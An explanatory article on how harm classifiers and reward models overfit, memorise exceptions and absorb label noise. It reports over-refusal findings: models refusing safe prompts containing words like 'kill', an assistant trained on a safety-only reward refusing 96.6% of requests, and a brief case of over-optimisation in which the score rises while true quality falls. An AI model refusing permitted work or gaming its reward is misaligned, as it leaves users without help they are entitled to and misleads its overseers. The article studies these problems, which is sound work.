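# Complexity penalties and overfitting in learned harm classifiers and reward models

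## How harm classifiers and reward models are trained

A harm classifier is a model that labels a prompt, conversation or other text as harmful or harmless, usually with a category such as violence or self-harm. A reward model scores responses and is trained to give higher scores to the responses that people prefer. Both are usually language models trained further on labelled examples. They replace human judges when there is too much text for people to review. A chat service may need to classify every message, and a training run may need scores for millions of responses.

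People or other language models supply the labels, and some labels are wrong. A model flexible enough to reproduce every label will also reproduce the mistakes, while one that is too simple will miss real exceptions to the general rule, such as a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal in order to stay below it. Training either a harm classifier or a reward model therefore requires deciding how much complexity to allow.

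### Filters and scores

Harm classifiers mostly work as filters. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes an arrangement in which an application sends the classifier each prompt along with the response of the assistant model (the language model that users talk to). The classifier labels the pair safe or unsafe, and the application passes or blocks it accordingly. Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a version that classifies a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the application can stop an unsafe response before it is complete. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories of harm and a third label between safe and unsafe, "controversial", for content on which applications may reasonably differ.

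Reward models are used mainly during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design as a language model with one small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token of a response into a single number, the score. Developers can draw several responses to one prompt and keep the highest-scoring one. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the assistant model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the assistant model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It was central to the success of the first ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training.

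A harm classifier can also serve as a reward. The Qwen team trained a small assistant model with a reward of 1 for each response that Qwen3Guard labelled safe and 0 for any other. An independent classifier then rated 100% of the test responses safe, but the refusal rate had risen from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team added a helpfulness score from a reward model and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3%, and the independent classifier still rated 98.1% of responses safe. Refusals could have risen under the first reward even if every label was correct, because refusing nearly everything is safe and that reward did not measure helpfulness. This is a case of over-optimisation, in which training raises the score while true quality falls. It has more ways to occur when a reward model has learned wrong labels.

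### Categories in the weights and policies in the input

Most harm classifiers have their definition of harm fixed in their weights. Developers list categories of harm, label examples by category and train the classifier on them, so they must retrain it to change the list. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard in this group. Meta built the first Llama Guard around six categories of its own and a later version around thirteen hazards from the industry body MLCommons. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Meta trained and tested each version within a single scheme. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a compact classifier, says the classifier's categories reflect one deployment policy rather than harm in general, so an operator with a different policy should relabel the data and retune the model.

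Other classifiers take a written policy as part of their input at run time. The policy says what counts as harmful and what is exempt, and an operator changes the classifier by editing the policy. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025), which *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes as a reasoning model further trained to label content under whatever policy it receives. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a mixed design, a classifier with 28 built-in categories that operators can extend, narrow or replace at run time.

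The division between classifiers with fixed categories and those that take a policy as input is not always clear. Qwen3Guard receives its policy as text with every request, but its developers trained it on labels for that one policy, so having a policy in the input does not show that it can apply a different one. A classifier designed to accept any policy may still apply it poorly. Zhang and colleagues gave fifteen models conversations together with sets of application-specific rules. The best of them, GPT-5.5, returned the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest of three levels. This is a harsh measure, since even one extra rule counts as a failure. For classifiers with fixed categories, Sandoval and Topcu measured the gap between the built-in standard and a deployer's own. On one dataset, a classifier named Beaver agreed with the deployer's written policy, as applied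 by a language-model judge, on 78.7% of items.

### Who supplies the labels

Language models now produce a large share of the labels, mainly because they are cheaper than human annotators. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. The Qwen3Guard team gathered 1.19 million examples, some with human labels and some synthetic, and had several Qwen models vote on the examples that lacked a label. The vote reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.) The team acknowledges that some annotation noise remained.

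For *GLiGuard* (2026), Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues had GPT-4.1 add harm categories to an existing dataset. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes an NVIDIA classifier trained on the written reasoning of another company's model, Qwen3-32B. Like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) generates the prompts too, using a taxonomy. Some of these prompts are harmless but resemble a harmful category in topic and wording, differing only in intent. The precedent for preference labels was Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), in which a language model picks whichever of two responses better fits a written principle.

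Sandoval and Topcu compared GPT-5-Nano with human annotators on two safety datasets and found agreement on 92% to 93% of items, which leaves open who was right about the rest. As a rule of thumb, Lambert regards human labels as noisy but not very biased, and machine labels as consistent but biased. A model can reproduce random errors only by memorizing individual examples, but it can learn a consistent bias as a general rule, often a simple one. Keeping the model simple therefore helps against random errors but does little against bias. Some disagreements are not errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may differ.

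### The two losses

Training adjusts a model's weights so as to lower a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the labels. A harm classifier outputs a probability p that an item is harmful. Let the label y be 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The binary cross-entropy loss is then

loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

with natural logarithms. A harmful prompt costs 0.11 if the classifier gives it p = 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives p = 0.1. Zaratiana and colleagues apply the formula separately to each of 14 harm categories, because one text can fall under several, and add up the results.

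A reward model has no such target, because nobody knows the correct score for a response. Labellers supply preference pairs instead: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

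loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, not as an absolute measure.

### One pair, and the same pair with its label flipped

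Suppose a user asks how to get rid of old medicines. Response A recommends returning them to a pharmacy, and response B recommends flushing them all down the toilet. The labeller prefers A. The reward model already scores A at 3 and B at 1, so the gap is 2 and the loss is small. The gradient, the slope that determines how strongly training changes each score, is also small, with size 1 − σ(2) = 0.119. Training therefore raises A's score and lowers B's only slightly.

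Now let the labeller click the wrong button. The scores are the same, but B counts as "chosen" and the gap becomes −2.

| | Correct label (A better) | Flipped label (B better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, chosen minus rejected | 2 | −2 |
| Probability of the given label | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Loss | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| Push on the score of A | up, 0.119 | down, 0.881 |

The flipped label produces a gradient 7.4 times as large as the correct label does, in the opposite direction. At a gap of 4, the ratio would be about 55. The more confidently a reward model ranks a pair correctly, the larger the gradient from a wrong label on that pair relative to a right one.

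The effect of a mislabelled pair on a reward model depends on whether the model can distinguish it from similar pairs. Suppose ten of a hundred similar pairs have flipped labels. A model that treats all hundred alike minimises its loss where σ(gap) = 0.9, at a gap of about 2.2. It still ranks the responses correctly, but with less confidence than if all the labels were correct. A model flexible enough to treat each of the ten as its own case can fit all hundred labels and bring the loss close to zero, but it then ranks those ten pairs wrongly.

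The Bradley–Terry loss is the logistic loss, a standard loss for two-way classification, applied to preference pairs. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each pair as one item, labelled +1 if the first response is better and −1 if the second is, so swapping the responses flips the label. The item's score is r(first) − r(second). The Bradley–Terry loss is then log(1 + e^−z), where z is the label times the score. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) writes the same loss as binary cross-entropy with a label of 0 or 1. A harm classifier that gives a harmful prompt p = 0.881 therefore has the same losses as in the table when a labeller marks the prompt harmless by mistake. The equivalence also holds for direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, because the assistant model's own probabilities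 take the place of the scores.

### Overfitting, underfitting and regularisation

Training error is the share of training examples on which a model's output differs from the label. Held-out error is the same measure on data that developers set aside and never train on. A model overfits when it fits peculiarities of the training labels that do not hold in new data, and the usual symptom is a held-out error well above the training error. A model underfits when it is too simple to capture the real pattern, so both errors are high. Regularisation is any measure taken during training to reduce overfitting. One form is a complexity penalty, which scores a model worse the more complicated it is.

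In an invented example, twenty training prompts all contain the word "kill". Ten are about killing people, and ten are about killing weeds, bacteria and computer processes. One label is wrong because a labeller marked a question about killing a "zombie process" as harmful, not knowing that the term means a finished program still on the computer's list of processes. The held-out set has 100 new prompts with correct labels, of which 50 are about killing people and four are about killing zombie processes.

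| Rule: flag the prompt if it contains | Clauses | Training error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 1 | 9 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| "kill", with a person as the target | 2 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 100 |
| "kill", with a person or a zombie process as the target | 3 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 100 |

The one-clause rule underfits and the three-clause rule overfits. Training error alone would select the three-clause rule. Adding a penalty of two training mistakes per clause gives the one-, two- and three-clause rules totals of 11, 5 and 6, so the two-clause rule is selected. Any penalty between one and eight mistakes per clause gives the same result. A smaller penalty selects the three-clause rule, which includes the zombie clause, and a larger one selects the one-clause rule, which doesn't distinguish people from weeds.

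*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a harm classifier trained with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning. When the harmless prompts in the reinforcement stage resembled those from the supervised stage, the classifier earned near-perfect reward in training but lost accuracy on harmless prompts in testing. The remedy was to add harmless datasets that the supervised stage had not used.

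Reward models also overfit, and according to Lambert, the most common precaution is to go through the preference data only once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and the reward model overfit when OpenAI scattered the pairs from each prompt through the training data. OpenAI therefore put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch and averaged their losses.

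A complexity penalty alone cannot distinguish a labelling error from a real exception. Suppose the odd prompt in the invented example had asked how to kill the process that runs a hospital ventilator, and the labeller had marked it harmful on purpose. The training counts would be the same, so a penalty of two mistakes per clause would remove this real exception just as it removed the labelling error.

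How many special-case exceptions should a harm classifier, a reward model or a written policy contain? How can developers tell that a model has fitted wrong labels when the held-out labels often come from the same labellers? Which penalties and other methods prevent this, and to what extent do they also remove real exceptions? If a simpler model does predict new judgements better, does its simplicity reflect anything about harm, or only the penalty that someone chose for each clause?

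## Special-case exceptions and memorised examples

A special-case exception is a narrow set of cases whose correct label differs from the one that the general rule gives. To state this exactly, let g(x) be the general rule's label for a case x, and let f(x) be the label that the intended standard gives. A set of cases E is an exception to g if

f(x) ≠ g(x) for every x in E, and E is a small share of the cases that g covers.

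For a reward model, x is a preference pair and the label indicates which response is better. A general rule might favour the response that recommends seeing a doctor, with an exception for users who are doctors.

A labelling mistake does not create an exception, because f is the intended standard and not the label that someone assigned. "Small" has no exact limit, but if half the prompts that a rule flags are harmless, it makes more sense to call the rule wrong than to list its exceptions. The number of exceptions also depends on which rule someone starts from. "How do I kill a Python process?" is an exception to the rule "flag any prompt that contains 'kill'", but not to the rule "flag requests to kill a person", which doesn't cover it.

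### Where an exception is stored

An exception can be a clause in the written policy, such as "allow questions about lethal doses from clinicians who want to avoid them". It can be a group of training examples, such as thirty questions from nurses labelled "harmless". It can also be a local response in the model's weights, where the output changes for a small region of inputs and stays the same elsewhere. Developers can't read a local response directly from the weights, so they have to find it by trying many similar prompts.

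An exception may be present in the written policy, the labels or the trained classifier and missing from the others. If no training example illustrates a clause in the policy, that clause has no effect on a classifier with fixed categories. Labellers may share an unwritten exception that the policy writers never approved. A single wrong label can change how the classifier treats similar inputs in a way nobody intended. If the classifier takes the policy as input, editing the clause may be enough to change an exception, but only if the classifier applies the clause correctly, which even strong models often fail to do.

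### Thresholds, categories and shortcuts

Three other things can look like an exception. A shifted threshold changes the score at which a classifier flags a prompt, so it affects every prompt near the old cut-off, whatever the topic. A new category, such as cruelty to animals, is another general rule and can have exceptions of its own. A shortcut feature, such as the word "kill", is easy to detect and matches the labels in the training data, but it isn't what makes a case harmful. If a model relies on that word, every harmless use of it looks like a separate exception.

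Paired prompts help to tell these apart. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, safe targets ("kill weeds"), safe contexts such as video games, historical events, and private details of fictional characters. It adds 200 clearly unsafe contrasts, made by minimal edits such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

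A model that refuses both prompts in this pair may be relying on the word "kill". If it separates them but refuses "kill the lights", it has probably stored a narrow exception for computer processes. If it also separates pairs with targets that were not in its training data, it has learned something about targets. One pair cannot distinguish these explanations, and Röttger and colleagues varied the vocabulary within each type for a similar reason. They also warn that the suite can demonstrate a model's weaknesses but not its general strength, even when the model scores well.

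Their results for the models of 2023 show several of these patterns. The figures are full refusals. Partial refusals come on top.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
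| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

The guardrail prompt (standing instructions to be safe) made Mistral refuse more of everything, roughly as lowering its threshold for refusal would. But the effect was uneven. With the guardrail, Mistral refused to justify discrimination against Romani people but readily justified it against disabled people. GPT-4's errors were more like a missing exception, because it applied a privacy rule for real people to fictional ones. Of its 16 full refusals of safe prompts, 13 concerned the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

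Röttger and colleagues attribute most of the failures to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. They suspect that "killing" occurred mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training, but they could not check because Meta did not publish the data. With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 safe-context prompts. Word-matching cannot fully explain these refusals, because the reply to a question about killing someone in Call of Duty acknowledged the context and still refused to help "in a video game or in real life".

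A general complexity penalty would not remove this kind of overfitting. The rule "'killing' means refuse" is simpler than a rule that also depends on the target, so the penalty favours it. Training on contrasting pairs counters the overfitting more directly, because a rule based on the shared word gets one prompt in each pair wrong. Röttger and colleagues suggest such training, along with regularisation methods developed for this problem.

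Some refusals of safe prompts may be worth keeping. If a rule makes an exception for fiction, a malicious user can get around it by presenting any request as part of a novel. Röttger and colleagues accept that, to prevent this, a developer may refuse questions about staging a massacre for a television show.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Current models do much better on the older tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on ten public suites in August 2026 and found the classic over-refusal suites close to saturated. The refusals that remained were often inconsistent. Jordan sent every refused prompt outside the harmful group four more times, and each model refused between 9 and 144 prompts on some of these tries but not on others.

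Jordan also took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models no longer refused in 263 cases. The rewriting changed the wording as well as the purpose, but the result suggests that these models respond to what an answer would let someone do, not only to its topic.

Requests in specialist subjects are harder to judge. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 matched sets of three protein-design requests. The task is the same within each set, but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, then to a toxin or another high-risk target. Overall refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%, with Kimi K2.6 the highest. Since a third of the requests are benign, its rate implies that it refused more than four fifths of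 them.

Weidener and colleagues, at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, score each model by its refusal rate on high-risk requests minus its refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions but was no better at catching high-risk requests, which suggests it refused more harmless ones. The high-risk requests also describe legitimate research, so a high score doesn't show that a model's refusals are right. Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's high refusal rates more to access through its API than to the models' weights. If so, retraining the assistant model would not restore the missing exceptions.

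### Why a learner cannot tell an exception from a mistake

Suppose the earlier prompt about the hospital ventilator, labelled "harmful", appears among several hundred prompts about killing computer processes, nearly all labelled "harmless". The odd label may mark a real exception or a labeller's mistake. The text and label are the same in both cases, so the loss and gradient are too, and a learner with no outside knowledge of ventilators cannot tell the two cases apart. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, makes the general point that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups.

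What the learner should do depends on two rates that a single example cannot reveal. Let e be the share of such rare groups that are real exceptions, and q the rate at which labellers err on them. The probability that the odd label is correct is

e(1 − q) / [ e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q ]

If one rare group in ten is an exception to the general rule and labellers err 5% of the time, a label that contradicts the rule is correct with probability 0.68. If they err 20% of the time, the probability falls to 0.31. Such a label is more likely right than wrong only when exceptions are more common than labelling errors among cases of that kind. At the 20% error rate, a second, independent labeller who agrees with the label raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.64.

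### Feldman's argument for memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that following the usual advice to ignore a lone example that contradicts the pattern can substantially reduce accuracy. Feldman models data as a long-tailed mixture, with a few common subpopulations and a great many rare ones, as when photographs of birds include hundreds of species. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once.

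Some of these one-off examples come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of all cases. New data about the size of the training set will probably contain another such case, so memorising the label helps. Others come from subpopulations so rare that they will almost never appear again, and memorising them gains almost nothing. The learner cannot tell the two kinds apart from one example of each, so it has to memorise both to keep the useful ones.

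Feldman's main theorem puts a price on not doing so. For examples that appear once,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the model does not fit)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared once in the training data.

Suppose a harm classifier trains on 10,000 prompts, and the general rule mislabels two sets of rare groups. One set has 100 groups that each make up 1 in 10,000 prompts, and the other has 10,000 groups that each make up 1 in a million.

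| | 100 less rare groups | 10,000 very rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all prompts | 1% | 1% |
| Groups expected to appear exactly once | 37 | 99 |
| Error removed by memorising those examples | 0.37 points | 0.01 points |

About 136 groups appear only once in the training data. Memorising these examples reduces error by 0.38 percentage points. Nearly all of that reduction comes from 37 of them, but there is no way to tell from the training data which 37. Memorising the other 99 does no harm if every label is correct.

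Feldman's example uses Zipf's law, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A two-way classifier that guesses on these subpopulations has an error 4 percentage points above the lowest achievable 8.5%. Ignoring one-off examples adds almost no error if there are no subpopulations that each make up about 1/n of the data, where n is the number of examples.

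Wrong labels reduce the benefit of memorising but don't always remove it. Feldman multiplies this benefit by a margin, the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. For the ventilator prompt with a 5% error rate, the margin is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. With a 20% error rate, the given label is more likely wrong than right, so by this argument fitting it no longer helps. Memorising a wrong label in a well-represented group is unnecessary, because the neighbouring examples show what the label should have been, and it can do harm.

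The argument also affects the choice of a complexity penalty. Feldman shows that, in his model, a developer who used two standard theoretical measures of overfitting to decide how many labels to memorise would memorise none of the one-off examples. These measures must hold even when every such example is a useless outlier, so they cannot account for the benefit of memorising the useful ones.

### The memorisation score

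Feldman defines memorisation by comparing training runs with and without an example:

mem(i) = P(model gives example i its label, trained with i) − P(model gives example i its label, trained without i)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose a developer trains a classifier ten times with the ventilator prompt and ten times without it. The classifier labels the prompt "harmful" in nine of the first ten runs and one of the second ten, so the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the same test, an ordinary question about killing weeds gets its label in all twenty runs and scores 0. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if its score is above a fixed value such as 0.5.

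The mislabelled question about a zombie process could score 0.8 too. The formula uses the label in the training set, right or wrong, so high scores identify examples worth checking but not which of them are mislabelled. In expectation, the average score over a training set equals the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data.

Feldman summarises later work with Chiyuan Zhang that estimated the score on standard image collections, using a method that needs less computation. The memorised images were a mix of mislabelled pictures, outliers, and correctly labelled but unusual pictures. Removing the memorised images from training significantly reduced accuracy on new images. In many cases, removing an image reduced accuracy on particular test images that looked like it, as the theory predicts.

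The evidence for language is thinner. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first check of the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also combine memorised rare examples to handle cases it has not seen. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns, however, that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far some of the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. Whether memorising helps with harm labels is uncertain, because labellers probably err most on unusual prompts.

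### Rare groups under compression and strong regularisation

If accuracy on rare groups depends on memorised examples, then methods that limit memorisation should reduce accuracy on those groups first. Feldman's clearest evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the model. On photographs of house numbers, a model trained privately reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same model trained without privacy. The gap was smaller on handwritten digits, which are more uniform, with 98% accuracy for private training and 99.2% without it. Another study found that the images that private models misclassified were mostly outliers or unusual examples, and a third found that accuracy fell more for less well represented groups. Feldman gives the same explanation for the uneven effects of model compression, which shrinks a network during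 or after training.

An earlier paper seems to support the opposite conclusion. It found that some regularisation methods made a network worse at fitting random labels without much reducing its accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning does not require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, so the methods had not prevented memorisation where it was useful. Only two methods left a few real labels unfitted, and with those, accuracy on new data fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

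All these experiments used images, and a harm classifier built on a large language model starts with far more background knowledge, but the same measurement problem applies. If nurses' questions about lethal doses are 0.1% of all prompts, a compressed classifier can get every one of them wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Developers will notice this loss only if they keep a separate test set for that exception.

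### Judging new exceptions from reasons

People handle many exceptions that they have never met. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, collected judgements on 148 short scenarios about breaking one of three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no "cannonballing" (jumping in with a big splash) at a summer camp's pool. The scenarios varied in whether the action defeated the rule's purpose, who benefited and who suffered. In the queue scenarios, 88% of participants would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip ahead, and 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours do so.

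The pool rule is the most informative because the researchers invented it, so no participant could have learned a list of its exceptions. In some scenarios the camp had banned cannonballs because splashes ruined the children's art, and in others because the noise distracted them. When the purpose was to protect the art, 32% would allow a jump by a girl who makes little noise but a big splash. When the purpose was quiet, 70% would allow a jump by a child escaping a bee. Participants weighed the rule's purpose against what else was at stake, though a sizeable minority disagreed each time. All the participants lived in the United States.

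Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied queues more closely, with 25 scenarios and 301 participants. Approval of cutting in line varied by degrees across scenarios. The answers did not fit the rule "never cut in line", even with one exception for people who don't want the main service, such as a customer who only needs a clean spoon. The single measure that correlated best with approval was participants' estimates of how much worse off people would be if everyone in that situation cut in line. The same participants gave both the verdicts and the estimates, so the verdicts may have influenced the estimates. A long enough list of exceptions could also reproduce any 25 results, so the invented pool rule is better evidence that people use reasons.

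The language models of 2022 mostly applied the rule as written. Almost 99% of InstructGPT's errors on Jin and colleagues' scenarios were refusals to allow an exception that most people would allow. In 79% of cases, its explanations quoted the literal rule without mentioning the new circumstances. Jin and colleagues had it answer questions about the rule's purpose and about gains and losses before giving a verdict, and its F1 score rose from 54% to 64%. Its accuracy reached only 66%, compared with 61% for always answering "no".

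A more recent attempt learns the reasons from data. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral on 300 scenarios covering six actions, such as stealing or killing to protect someone. Their system groups the 50 scenarios for each action into contexts that drew similar judgements. A language model then describes each context with yes-or-no features, and the system learns a weight for each one. Its predictions matched the majority judgement about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models asked directly. That baseline is weak, since picking one of three answers at random would match about a third of the time. The features can also be wrong. In the paper's worked example, a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn at night, and the system records an "armed attacker" although the scenario mentions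 no weapon.

Feldman's argument is compatible with this approach, because it implies that a model needs to memorise a label only when it cannot predict that label from the rest of the data. A classifier that had learned to flag requests whose answers would help someone hurt a person could allow requests about killing weeds, lights and Python processes without storing an exception for each. It could also separate the two odd labels that looked identical before, because stopping a ventilator can kill a patient and removing a zombie process hurts nobody. The classifier would still need to store some exceptions, such as an operator's decision to allow violent song lyrics but not violent poems, which no general reason about harm would predict.

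## Label noise, disagreement and gaps in the definition

The definition of an exception assumed an intended standard that gives every case one correct label. Disagreement between labellers puts that assumption in doubt. One of them may have made a mistake, but they may also hold different values, or the written policy may not settle the case. Most datasets keep only the final label, so the training data doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement.

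### Mistakes, values and gaps

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace disagreement over safety labels to these sources and propose a different remedy for each. They note that many safety datasets have only one label for each prompt and its response. Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour and the assistant model refuses. A labeller who should judge only the response may mark the refusal unsafe because of the prompt. The remedy for this mistake is to correct the label and train labellers better.

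Better training does not remove lasting differences in values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether an AI system's responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to differences in their frameworks and norms. Declaring one side wrong would discard expert judgement. A developer can instead model the disagreement, for example by predicting what share of psychiatrists would object to a response.

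A specification gap is a case that the written policy does not settle. For example, a policy may ban "offensive language" without saying whether a teacher may quote it in a lesson, so two careful labellers with the same values can disagree. The policy writers then need to decide, and if they allow the quotation, they create an exception.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that gaps and values are hard to separate. Under one published principle, outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", and any ruling on what that requires favours some people's understanding of those values over others'.

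Repeated labels can narrow down the cause. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research that splits the error in a label into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the labeller + circumstances of the occasion

A labeller who gives the same item different labels on different days was probably tired or distracted. If two labellers disagree and each repeats the same answer, the cause is something stable, but it can't be identified from the labels alone. In one of Chew and colleagues' examples, one labeller lacks medical knowledge and is wrong about vitamin D every time. For the psychiatrists, the cause is a professional outlook. A second version of the model gives each labeller their own "true" label, and Chew and colleagues offer a test of which version fits a dataset better. They tried the test on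 a language task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), not on harm.

Oesterling and colleagues try to recover each labeller's implicit rules from the labels alone, because people's explanations of their own judgements are costly to collect and often inaccurate. They describe each text by which of 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", it contains, and fit a simple model of which concepts lead a given labeller to answer "unsafe". The models predict the labels of language-model labellers with more than 80% accuracy. However, a concept in these models can only make a text less safe or have no effect. If a labeller flags weapons except in museum catalogues, the model cannot represent the exception directly by giving "museum" a negative weight.

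### Four kinds of label noise

Once there is a standard, the labels have a well-defined error rate. Let f(x) again be the label that the intended standard gives to a prompt x, and let y be the label in the dataset. The flip probability is the probability that y differs from f(x). *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) reviews the usual assumptions about this probability and adds labeller-dependent noise. The examples below are invented.

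| Kind of noise | Flip probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | P(y ≠ f(x)) = q for every prompt | Labellers click the wrong button on 3% of prompts |
| Class-conditional | q₁ if f(x) is "harmful", q₀ if f(x) is "harmless" | Cautious labellers get 10% of harmless prompts wrong but only 1% of harmful ones |
| Instance-dependent | ρ(x), which varies with the prompt | Labellers err on 1% of questions about recipes and 40% of questions about lethal doses |
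| Labeller-dependent | ρⱼ(x), which also varies with the labeller j | Only one labeller doesn't know what a "zombie process" is |

For preference pairs, the two classes are "first response better" and "second response better". Class-conditional noise then means that labellers favour one position, such as the response they read first.

Labeller-dependent noise includes sabotage. Dawson and Polikar model a hostile labeller who gives the second most likely label. With only two labels, that is the one the labeller believes is wrong. In their experiments on images of digits, the leading noise-correction methods of 2021 failed on labels of this kind.

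Noisy labels alone generally do not reveal the flip probabilities, as Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM*, a paper on reward models. If 30% of the labels on some type of prompt are "harmful", the prompts may be harmless and mislabelled 30% of the time, or harmful and mislabelled 70% of the time. *CleanRM* therefore relies on a small set of clean labels, which developers can get from expert audits or repeated labelling.

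### Why noise on hard prompts is worst for exceptions

Reward models tolerate random label noise fairly well. In an experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), half the training labels were arbitrary, and average accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%. Guessing would give about 50%. Random flips do limited damage because most groups of similar examples still have mostly correct labels. However, a benchmark average can hide a model's failure on a rare exception.

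Real labelling errors are not spread evenly across preference pairs. *CleanRM* gives an example in which the user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one response changes it to 2 PM, so nearly every labeller will choose the other response. In a second example, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy, and labellers split. *CleanRM* treats the split as noise around a true preference for practical help, although it could equally be a difference of values.

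An invented example shows how this affects exceptions. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 training labels are wrong, that 1,000 of the prompts are hard, and that 100 of those hard prompts fall under a real exception to the general rule. The fourth row of the table is based on the same assumption as the ventilator example, that one rare group in ten is a real exception.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors only on hard prompts |
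|---|---|---|
| Flip probability for the exception's prompts | 4% | 40% |
| Wrong labels among those 100 prompts | 4 | 40 |
| Training mistakes saved by a clause for the exception | 92 | 20 |
| Probability that a single label contradicting the rule is correct | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Unanimous labels needed before an exception is more likely than not | 1 | 6 |

Both columns have the same total noise. With errors spread evenly, a clause for the exception fixes 96 training mistakes and causes 4. With errors only on hard prompts, it fixes 60 and causes 40. A complexity penalty of 50 mistakes per clause would keep the exception in the first case and remove it in the second.

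The six-label figure also assumes that labellers err independently. If an ambiguous prompt misleads them all the same way, six labels may provide little more information than one. When the flip probability exceeds one half, collecting more labels adds support for the wrong answer.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, show how instance-dependent noise enters the expected training loss:

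expected loss at x = (1 − ρ(x)) × loss against the correct label + ρ(x) × loss against the wrong label

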